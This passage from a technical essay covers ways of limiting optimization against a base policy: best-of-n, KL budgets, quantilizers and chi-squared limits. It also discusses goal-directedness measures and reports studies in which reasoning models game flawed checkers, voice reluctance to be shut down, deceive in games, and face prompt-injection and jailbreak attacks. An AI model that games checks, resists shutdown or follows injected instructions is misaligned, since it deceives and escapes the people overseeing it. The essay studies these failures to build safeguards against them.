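Of the policies that give the command a 27.2% chance, the one with the least divergence from the base policy keeps all other outputs in their original proportions. As with a pass/fail scorer, there are then only two likelihood ratios. The command is 272,000 times as likely as before, which contributes 0.272 × ln 272,000 = 0.272 × 12.51 = 3.40 nats. Every other output is 0.728 times as likely, which contributes 0.728 × ln 0.728 = −0.23 nats. The total divergence is 3.17 nats.

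| Base probability of the output | Best-of-64, at most | Any policy within 3.17 nats, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 62 in 1,000 | 56% |
| 1 in a million | 64 in a million | 27% |
| 1 in a trillion | 64 in a trillion | 13% |

If the command becomes a million times rarer under the base policy, the limit for best-of-64 also falls by a factor of a million, while the limit under the KL budget only halves. KL divergence averages the log-ratio over all outputs, so one output can have an enormous ratio if the others change little, whereas log n limits the log-ratio of each output separately. To guarantee a probability of at most 64 in a million, the KL budget would have to be about 0.0002 nats, which allows hardly any selection.

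The 27% risk applies to methods that control only the average, such as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and not to best-of-64, which has both limits.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer chooses in a way that caps the likelihood ratio. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced her work in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market. If the system maximizes a utility function that leaves out market crashes, it has no reason to avoid causing one.

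A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by score and returns a random one from the top fraction q, with odds proportional to base probability. At q = 1 it is the base policy, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximizer. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a definition that also covers tied scores. Under it, if 10% of programs pass a test suite and q is 20%, every passing program becomes five times as likely, so together they get half of the probability. The failing programs share the other half in their original proportions.

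A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy, so for any measure of harm that is never negative, its expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. This bound holds even for harms the designer didn't anticipate. With q = 1%, for example, a market crash that nobody considered when writing the utility function is at most 100 times as likely as under the base policy.

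Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal in a particular sense. Suppose we know only that the cost is never negative and that its average under the base policy is at most C. We want the highest expected score from a policy whose expected cost is guaranteed to be at most C/q. The proof has two steps:

1. In the worst case, all of the cost belongs to the single output whose probability the policy raised by the largest factor. That factor then multiplies the expected cost, so the guarantee holds only if no factor exceeds 1/q.
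2. Under this cap, the best policy raises the highest-scoring output to 1/q times its base probability, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. That happens once it has covered the top fraction q, so this policy is the quantilizer.

According to a comment on *explained simply quantilizers*, this theorem is the important part of the work, since staying close to a safe policy is already common practice. The commenter recommends something like quantilization when it is easy to specify a policy known to be safe but hard to specify anything about the cost. A developer who knows more can do better, for instance by filtering out every draft that deletes files.

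For varied outputs, rewind-and-repeat with a threshold that a fraction q of drafts reach is a quantilizer. Ranking methods by KL divergence can put them in the wrong order for safety. For example, a quantilizer with q = 2/65 has the same 98.5% win rate as best-of-64 but a higher KL divergence, at 3.48 nats compared with 3.17. Its guarantee against rare harm is still about twice as strong, because it makes no output more than 32.5 times as likely as under the base policy, while best-of-64 can make an output 64 times as likely.

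### Whether the base policy is safe and how much a cap allows

The guarantee is relative to the base policy. If one base draft in 100 is harmful, best-of-64 has at most a 47% chance of producing harm, and it reaches that limit if the scorer scores the harmful drafts highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, even though no particular apple is certain to be good. The paper then discusses where a trusted distribution could come from. Human actions seem a natural choice, but people sometimes do terrible things, and a model that imitates them may make errors of its own.

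If a developer checks a million base drafts and finds no harmful ones, the harm rate is below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence, and best-of-64 returns a harmful draft less than about 0.02% of the time. The developer can check these drafts much more carefully than would be practical for every answer in deployment. However, the developer must be able to recognize harm, and the result covers only prompts like those in the test.

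The guarantee also requires that costs can't be negative. *when to use quantilization* points out that Taylor's argument fits situations where the true value of an action can't be much better than its score suggests but can be much worse. Suppose half of the base policy's outputs do 100 units of unmeasured harm and the other half do 100 units of unmeasured good. The average cost is zero, so the bound of 1/q times that average is also zero, but a quantilizer with q = 1/2 could return only the harmful half. For the bound to hold, the harm has to be counted separately from the good.

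Another objection is that a cap strong enough to be safe makes the system much less useful. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts the intuition that finding a reward hack takes more optimization than finding the desired behavior. But it argues that optimizing less restricts all of a system's planning and execution, so it does not expect the gain in safety to justify the lost capability. It also discusses limiting the kind of optimization rather than the amount. In myopic training, for example, developers never update the system on outcomes beyond a short horizon, so training doesn't reward elaborate plans whose benefits come later.

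The n-fold bound makes the objection precise, because it limits good outputs as strictly as bad ones. If the base policy would write a certain proof once in a million attempts, best-of-64 produces it less than 64 times in a million. But if the base policy solves a task 1% of the time, best-of-64 can raise this to as much as 47%, while the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster stays below 64 in a million. A cap is therefore useful when the base policy produces good solutions much more often than disasters. When both are equally rare, a cap loose enough to reliably find the good solution gives almost no protection. Developers can improve this balance by training a better base policy, though they then have to check its safety again.

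### Many steps and many uses

The bound weakens when a system selects at every step. Each step can multiply the likelihood ratio by n, so after T steps the limit is n^T. With four candidates per step, this limit exceeds a million after ten steps and no longer protects against the destructive command in the earlier example.

Whether the risk grows this fast depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten particular steps, and the base policy takes each one a quarter of the time, so it completes the plan about one time in a million. If the scorer favors these steps, choosing the best of four candidates at each step completes the plan 2.2% of the time, and choosing the best of sixteen completes it about 90% of the time. Choosing among sixteen complete plans would generate as much text as choosing among sixteen candidates at each step, but would complete the harmful plan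 at most about 15 times in a million.

Now suppose the harm comes from a single bad step, and the base policy's chance of taking it is at most one in a million in every situation. Selecting the best of four at each of fifty steps then gives a total risk of at most 200 in a million, because the factors of four add across steps instead of multiplying. The one-in-a-million limit has to hold in every situation because selection can lead the system into situations where the base policy behaves worse. For example, a base policy that almost never deletes files in normal work might do so fairly often once a disk is full, and the scorer might give higher scores to steps that fill the disk.

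One remedy is to apply the cap to the whole course of action. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* does this for decision processes with finitely many states and actions. As in Taylor's work, the designer knows only a limit on the expected harm under a reference distribution. The post gives an algorithm that computes the resulting policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing in this setting is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization. A language model has far too many possible conversations to list as states, so the algorithm doesn't directly give a practical method for language models.

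The total risk also grows with use, even if every answer stays within its limit. If a service returns a million answers a day and the base policy is harmful once in a million drafts, best-of-64 can produce 64 harmful answers a day. If a single harmful answer is enough to cause a disaster, the probability of at least one in 10,000 uses is as much as 47%, compared with 1% for the base policy. MIRI also reports that quantilizers can do poorly in repeated games. Users add more selection when they keep asking for new answers until they like one. Someone who looks at five answers, each the best of 64, is choosing from 320 drafts.

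### Heavy-tailed scoring errors

A KL budget can also let a policy earn a very high proxy reward without improving the true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. Whether this failure happens depends on how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. Financial returns are a standard example, while a bell curve is light-tailed.

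Their first theorem says that if a score is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof increases the probability of scores above some high threshold t to c/t. Each such output scores more than t, so the average rises by at least about c. The divergence is approximately

(c/t) · log[ (c/t) / F(t) ],

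where F(t) is the base policy's chance of exceeding t. With heavy tails, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises. The gain of c remains, and c can be any number.

For example, let F(t) be 1/t³ for t above 1. A policy could behave normally 99% of the time and otherwise return a random output that scores above 1,000. Such outputs score 1,500 on average, so the overall average rises by about 15 points, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. If the policy instead returns a random output that scores above one million once in 100,000 answers, the average again rises by about 15 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, F(t) = e^−t, a gain of around 10 points would take about 10 nats at any high threshold.

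If the true reward is light-tailed, it can hardly change at such small divergences, so almost all of the improvement in proxy reward comes from the scorer's errors. The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence will more likely grow together, which may still improve the true reward. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget, because once the proxy reward is large, a policy gains more by making its rare errors more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

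Tests of two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts found mostly light-tailed scores, and a search for texts with extreme scores found nothing that would make the attack work. Using the best text from that search in 1% of answers would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The theorem's heavy-tail condition therefore didn't seem to hold for these models, though the search covered only a tiny share of possible texts. Clipping the reward to a fixed range rules out heavy tails, but it also gives all losses beyond the limit the same reward, so a trading system would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming enormous.

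Light tails are not sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues prove that they lead to unlimited true reward as the KL penalty shrinks, provided that the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton nevertheless saw true quality fall, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality were related in those experiments. In one of their examples, the true reward follows a standard bell curve and the scorer is exact, except that it adds random noise to answers within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero for every level of quality. But at very high scores, nearly all answers are mediocre ones with lucky noise, and their true reward never gets beyond one standard deviation above average. (The paper says that it returns to the average, but the stated distributions give a limit of one standard deviation.)

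A cap on the likelihood ratio doesn't solve this problem. Kwa and colleagues also study a rule that returns a random output above a score threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails, the average true reward falls back to the base policy's level as the threshold rises. The quantilizer's limit on rare harm still holds, but selecting by score no longer improves the answers.

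### Staying close to an imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a system can be close to a base policy trained to imitate trusted people without being close to those people. Developers often train the base policy this way, hoping that a system close to it will also be close to the people it imitates.

An imitator trained on limited data can't rule out an action that the trusted people never take, and might give it a 1% chance. The imitator still predicts the people very well, with a divergence of only 0.01 nats averaged over their behavior. A new system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does something they never do.

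The main theorem makes this worse by showing that a system can seek out such actions. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave, and gives each one an initial weight of 2^−L, where L is the length of its program in bits. This is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out. The proof goes as follows:

1. Pick an event that has never happened. For each hypothesis, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens and afterward predicts behavior that earns nearly the maximum reward.
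2. The variant's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which is enough to describe the event, the reward function and a search for high-reward actions.
3. The event hasn't happened yet, so the hypothesis and its variant fit the data equally well. The variants therefore keep at least about 2^−Δ of the total weight, however much data there is.
4. A system can wait for the event and then behave as the variants predict. This adds about Δ bits of divergence once, and almost nothing afterward.

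Δ can be small if reward is easy to describe and the event is simple. More training data helps only because, as it accumulates, fewer simple events have yet to occur for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly, since the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They also assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because a system could achieve it only by taking control of its own reward signal.

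If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator's chance of switching to this behavior is about one in a million, the same as for the destructive command. A system with a KL budget of 3.17 nats could switch about 27% of the time, while choosing the best of 64 complete courses of action would keep the chance below about 0.006%.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model, as the base policy. The trained system played a teacher talking to a student, also played by Mixtral, and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The researchers limited the KL divergence over a whole 256-token conversation to 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scorer rated as neutral, and the rest of the conversation was silent. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, because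 once the silence had begun, Mixtral also assigned high probability to more silence.

GPT-3.5 judged pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat version 89% of the time and to the 10-nat version 85% of the time. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should look at total divergence instead of divergence per token. They note that the experiment doesn't test the whole theory, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, and both the model and the training were too weak to produce the failure that the theorem describes.

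One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the people it imitates behave, and gives each action the lowest probability under any of them. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks for help. If the true description of the people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then within the same divergence of the people, and it never takes an action that they would never take.

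There is no known practical way to compute this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step toward one, but are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept some loss of capability, expecting the approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible.

### Chi-squared divergence over visited states

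In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) keep the idea of staying near a base policy, but they replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence and apply it to the situations a system gets into as well as the actions it takes.

Chi-squared divergence is the average likelihood ratio over the new policy's outputs, minus one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a very large ratio counts for much less. The coverage used by Huang and colleagues is chi-squared divergence plus one. For each measure, the following table shows how likely a one-in-a-million output could become under any policy that stays within the largest value best-of-64 can have.

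| Quantity with a limit | Limit | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood ratio | 64 | 0.0064% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 31.3 | 0.56% |
| KL divergence | 3.17 nats | 27% |
| Total variation | 0.92 | 92% |

Limiting chi-squared divergence also rules out the earlier trick with heavy-tailed scores. The policy that returned outputs scoring above 1,000 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. Raising the threshold to one million increases this to about 100 million, even though the KL divergence falls. This works only if the scores have finite variance. If F(t) were 1/t^1.5, chi-squared divergence would also approach zero as the threshold rose.

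Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r above zero under the base policy. They say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. Measuring each reward's gain over the base policy in its own standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The proof looks at the part of the proxy reward that the true reward doesn't predict. Under the base policy, this part has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise its average by at most the square root of that variance times χ². Any proxy gain beyond this must come from the true reward.

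With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.63 standard deviations. The bound is much less informative for strong selection. If scores follow a bell curve, best-of-64 raises proxy reward by about 2.34 standard deviations, and the bound guarantees a true gain only if r is above about 0.91.

The other change matters for systems that act over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the true reward was the patient's health, but the proxy put more weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its actions always looked similar while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The distribution of states visited shows this drift directly. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no limit on the average difference in actions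 can guarantee the true reward. A limit on KL divergence summed over the whole treatment would also limit the change in states, but small differences at each step can add up to a large total.

They trained policies in five settings and compared the limits by true reward. Each figure is the median of five runs with the best penalty strength. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

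| Setting | Base policy | No limit | KL, actions | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Without a limit, every policy did much worse than the base policy. Including the states in the limit helped most in glucose control, where limiting only the actions gave no improvement. Switching from KL to chi-squared then added little there. In the traffic and pandemic settings the switch helped about as much as including the states did, and in the tomato task it helped much more. In the fifth setting, a chatbot, limits on states and on actions are equivalent because a response counts as a single choice. Chi-squared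 reached 16.94 and KL 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy, but the KL results varied by 0.27 between runs, so the difference between chi-squared and KL is weak evidence that chi-squared is better.

The comparison also used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method, an advantage no method would have in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared limits and limits on divergence over states worked over a wider range of strengths, so a developer who has to guess the strength might do better with them. But divergence over states is harder to measure. The researchers had to train a second network to estimate it by telling the two policies' behavior apart.

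*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same definition of a correlated proxy and applies robust optimization, which looks for a policy that does well even in the worst case consistent with what is known. The method still needs a value for the correlation, and a sample of the base policy's behavior may overstate it. Suppose a proxy is perfect except that it ignores a one-in-a-million disaster that is 1,000 standard deviations worse than an ordinary outcome. The true correlation is about 0.71, but a sample of 10,000 outputs will almost certainly contain no disaster and give a correlation of 1, in which case the formula sets the penalty to zero.

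## Whether the measures detect goal-directed behaviour

Suppose two systems each write 64 drafts, and one returns the draft with the best spelling while the other returns the draft most likely to make the reader believe something false. Both apply six selection bits. If outputs are varied and neither scorer produces ties, both systems also have a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from the base policy, because the formula log n − (n − 1)/n depends only on the number of drafts, n.

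Total variation, chi-squared and Rényi divergence wouldn't distinguish the two systems either, because here they depend on the number of drafts and not on the scorer. The expected optimization power is also the same for both systems if each system's own scorer ranks the outcomes.

The difference appears only when we look at a particular feature of the output. Suppose half of the base policy's drafts are well spelled, half are misleading, and the two features are independent. Each system chooses among four drafts, the first using a scorer that favours good spelling and the second using one that favours misleading content. The first system returns a well-spelled draft 15 times out of 16 and a misleading one half the time, while the second does the reverse. Both diverge from the base policy by 0.46 nats. If we record only whether the returned draft is misleading, the first system's divergence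 is zero and the second's is still 0.46 nats. But we have to choose that feature ourselves, because neither n nor the total divergence identifies it.

Whether a system counts as goal-directed depends on both what the scorer rewards and how far the rewarded consequences extend beyond the text. A spelling scorer needs only the text, but a scorer that rewards causing false beliefs has to predict what a reader will believe, and a scorer for business plans might have to predict a year of events.

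We also need to know whether the system keeps the same aim when circumstances change. If readers become suspicious of confident claims, a system that merely has a habit of confident phrasing will keep using it and no longer fool them, while a system that chooses outputs that make readers believe something false will switch to cautious phrasing. The second system's outputs change more because its aim has stayed the same, so a measure of change in outputs could easily mislead us about whether its aim is stable.

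### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from supposing that the system pursues a given utility function. The calculation has three steps:

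1. Choose the decisions to explain and a utility function that might explain them.
2. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. These policies describe how agents with that goal would behave at every level of competence.
3. Find the one that best predicts the system's actual decisions, and compare its predictions with uniform random guessing.

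Writing π for the system's policy, u for the uniform policy and m for a policy from the second step,

MEG = max over m of E_π[ log m(decision) − log u(decision) ],

summed over decisions if there are several. For a single decision, each m is a tilted policy with the uniform policy as its base.

The paper's example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes it wants cheese also gives this move a probability of 80%, for an average log-probability of −0.50 nats. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese has an MEG of 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two options.

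Rearranging the definition connects it to the measures used so far:

MEG = KL(π ‖ u) − min over m of KL(π ‖ m).

The first term is the system's divergence from random behavior, and the second is the part of that divergence that the proposed goal can't explain. In the example with spelling and misleading drafts, suppose the utility depends only on whether the draft misleads and the options are the four combinations of features. The system that selects for misleading drafts then has a MEG of 0.46 nats and the one that selects for spelling has a MEG of zero, although their KL divergences are equal.

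Rescaling the utility function doesn't change MEG, and MEG is zero for any utility that the system's decisions can't affect. MEG also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores the same 0.69 nats as one that always runs toward it, because its behavior is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

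When the goal is unknown, one can take the highest MEG over a set of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal area while wind pushes it toward a cliff. When the goal area was one square, the best possible agent scored 37.8 nats on its actual reward. When it was three squares, the best possible agent scored only 16.8, because more policies do well on an easy goal and success is weaker evidence of pursuing it. Searching over other utility functions in the three-square case still gave a score of 33.6, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this better. The highest-scoring goal can therefore differ from the one that produced the behavior.

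For the one-square goal, the search found a score of 34.3, less than the actual reward's 37.8. The search uses gradient ascent on a neural network, which can get stuck below the maximum, so in practice it gives only a lower bound.

### What the score depends on

The score depends on which goals are considered. If the set includes every utility function over the system's own actions, then every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A system can also score low because the set omits the goal it pursues, so a low score means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of goal-directedness.

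MEG gives partial information about how far into the future a system's goals extend. If all of a system's influence on next week passes through tomorrow's state of the world, its MEG toward tomorrow's state is at least as high as its MEG toward next week's. Evidence of a long-term goal should therefore also appear in the score for tomorrow, but a high score for tomorrow could come from a system that has no goal for next week.

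MEG describes behavior only in the situations the system encounters, so it does not show whether the system would keep the same aim in different circumstances. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations. A goal can also predict behavior well only because it happens to coincide with the real goal. The paper suggests that observing the system under deliberate changes to its environment might distinguish the two goals. Calculating MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be infeasible for large systems.

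*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition and in attempts to find goals in a model's internal states. MEG's dependence on the chosen variables supports part of this criticism. But KL divergence also depends on a chosen base policy, and it is still useful when that policy is stated. MEG could likewise be useful relative to a stated set of goals.

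A harder problem for any behavioral measure is that different goals can lead to the same actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with misaligned goals may be helpful because helpfulness serves those goals. If a misaligned goal and the goal of being helpful lead to the same action in a test, the test can't distinguish them, however many nats of predictive improvement it measures.

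### Whether language models use the abilities they have

MEG rises with competence, so a clumsy system that is trying hard can score lower than a skilled one that isn't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

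Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choice would give 15 centimeters on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17, and it achieves 16.5. Its score is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model with poor measuring skill can still score 1 if it does as well as that skill permits.

The researchers estimated abilities by testing each part of a task separately. In the tower task, a model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has random error. They asked each model to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors, then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it made errors of the same size in the full task. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, or building them while the environment sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one.

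Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025. Most didn't fully use their abilities, most clearly when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap between what it could do and what it did.

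The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model. The score was also distinct from skill, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it.

The score covers only the goal given in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might take few measurements because it is pursuing brevity well. The researchers also couldn't test reasoning models systematically, because those models often invented the environment's responses. The results therefore provide little evidence about the reasoning models that most later experiments on effort use.

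### More reasoning and misconduct

In those experiments, effort usually means the number of tokens a model writes before it answers, or a setting that influences this number. The system draws one output, so selection bits are zero throughout.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes results worse. In some runs they requested a reasoning budget, and in others they sampled five answers per question and ranked them by length. One task told the model it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probability statements or code, and asked how many fruits it had. With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer.

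They also used 15 sets of safety questions, one of which asked models whether they would accept being turned off. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with the most. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76%, while DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71% to 72%. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more about a reluctance to stop operating, though it often questioned whether this preference was real.

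This is weak evidence that effort increases self-preservation. The researchers focused on these questions because the answers showed the clearest pattern, and most of the other safety results were flat or noisy. The models also chose between statements and had no opportunity to prevent a shutdown.

Behaviour in tasks is more informative. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one, the file describing the task was empty, but the checker tested only the format of the answer, so a model could pass by inventing an answer. Low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort 16,000 for Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other models ran on their developers' own low and high settings.

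All six models exploited the flaws more often at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced the behavior. In a setting where models could log invalid sales to meet a quota, for example, Claude models logged them less often with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged them more often. Training seemed to matter more than effort. In four pairs of open models, the version with further reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited flaws 32% to 170% more often than the earlier version.

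More reasoning effort doesn't always help a model achieve a harmful aim. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5-mini played an imposter in a game of deception against crewmates who were trying to complete missions. Raising its reasoning effort lowered its win rate from 58% to 21% over 24 matches. The model kept delaying its attacks until there would be no witnesses, which gave the crewmates time to finish. One could describe this as more careful deception or as less effective pursuit of the goal. The paper treats the test as exploratory because it covers only one model.

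### More reasoning and honesty

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning made models from several families more likely to choose honesty, and that longer reasoning generally increased this likelihood further. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as a raise if they admitted that a colleague had done the praised work. The models chose either immediately or after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning. Without reasoning, they favored honesty about 80% of the time.

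The reasoning didn't work like a search for better arguments. When another model read the reasoning with the decision removed, it recognized about 97% of the cases that ended in honesty but only about 53% of those that ended in deception, close to chance. Deceptive choices were also less stable, and often became honest when the researchers reworded the question or sampled a new answer. Yuan and colleagues suggest that writing more text disturbs the model's state and moves it toward the more stable answer.

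Some of this difference in stability would arise even if deception had no special property. If a model randomly chose honesty 80% of the time, a new sample would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and only 20% of its honest ones. Still, the experiment shows that tokens can change a model's behaviour without an obvious scorer or a set of competing candidates, so counting tokens as search may be a mistake.

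### Systematic and erratic errors

A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, to test whether longer reasoning makes errors more consistent. They divided the error into bias, which remains after averaging a model's attempts, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. They call the share due to variance error-incoherence. It is 0 if a model always gives the same wrong answer and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

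Across science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, models' errors were most erratic on the tasks where they reasoned or acted longest. Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more erratic, though about equally accurate.

Raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An attempt may run long on its own because the model isn't making progress, whereas a larger budget may give the model more room to correct mistakes. Hägele and colleagues think error correction probably explains the budget result, but the developers don't publish how their budgets work.

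The paper concludes that failures of advanced systems may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, its tasks had well-defined correct answers and, in the researchers' view, no serious flaw in the training objective. They worry that if the objective is flawed, the resulting bias could dominate as models become more capable. The result also depends on which variable one measures. For example, if a system deceives each reader with a different story, its wording is erratic even though readers end up believing the same thing.

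The result also does not carry over to best-of-n. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of four answers, one of them correct, and the scorer gives the highest score to one of the wrong answers. With one draft, the errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers. With 64 drafts, the system returns the highest-scoring wrong answer practically every time, so its errors become almost entirely systematic. More selection by a fixed scorer can therefore make behavior look more goal-directed, even when longer reasoning makes it more erratic.

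### Resistance to attack

The clearest evidence that more reasoning can improve compliance comes from OpenAI's tests of o1-preview and o1-mini. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much the models reasoned while attackers tried to make them break rules. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage where the attacker tried to make it answer wrongly. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate generally fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. With more reasoning, instructions hidden on websites also stopped working in most settings.

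Forty people then attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. The researchers also tried each level's successful prompts on the other levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

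Extra reasoning helped models apply clear rules, but it helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker could rewrite a request for harmful advice as a general educational question, and more reasoning did little to stop it. Zaremba and colleagues point out that answering the rewritten question might not violate the policy. More reasoning can't settle whether it does if the policy doesn't clearly say.

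In some of the arithmetic tests, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful. The attacker told the model to multiply the correct answer by seven, which it couldn't do with very little reasoning. With somewhat more reasoning, it could follow the attacker's instruction, and with more still, it followed the original rule instead.

Two other papers suggest when inference computation improves robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that it helps more when models are already robust, so training has to provide some robustness for reasoning to build on. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found gains in smaller open models too, but more computation reduced robustness when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning. A longer chain of reasoning plausibly gives an attacker more text in which to find something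 harmful or secret.

### From tokens to bits

These experiments on effort measure tokens, sentences, actions, computation or a developer's setting, and none reports selection bits or KL divergence from a base policy. Hägele and colleagues do use KL divergence to divide errors into bias and variance, but they compare a model's answers with the correct answer and with its own average prediction. MEG is measured in nats, but its baseline is random behavior. So the results don't directly test whether bits or KL divergence predict conduct. Nobody can convert 16,000 reasoning tokens into bits without knowing how many alternatives the model considered.

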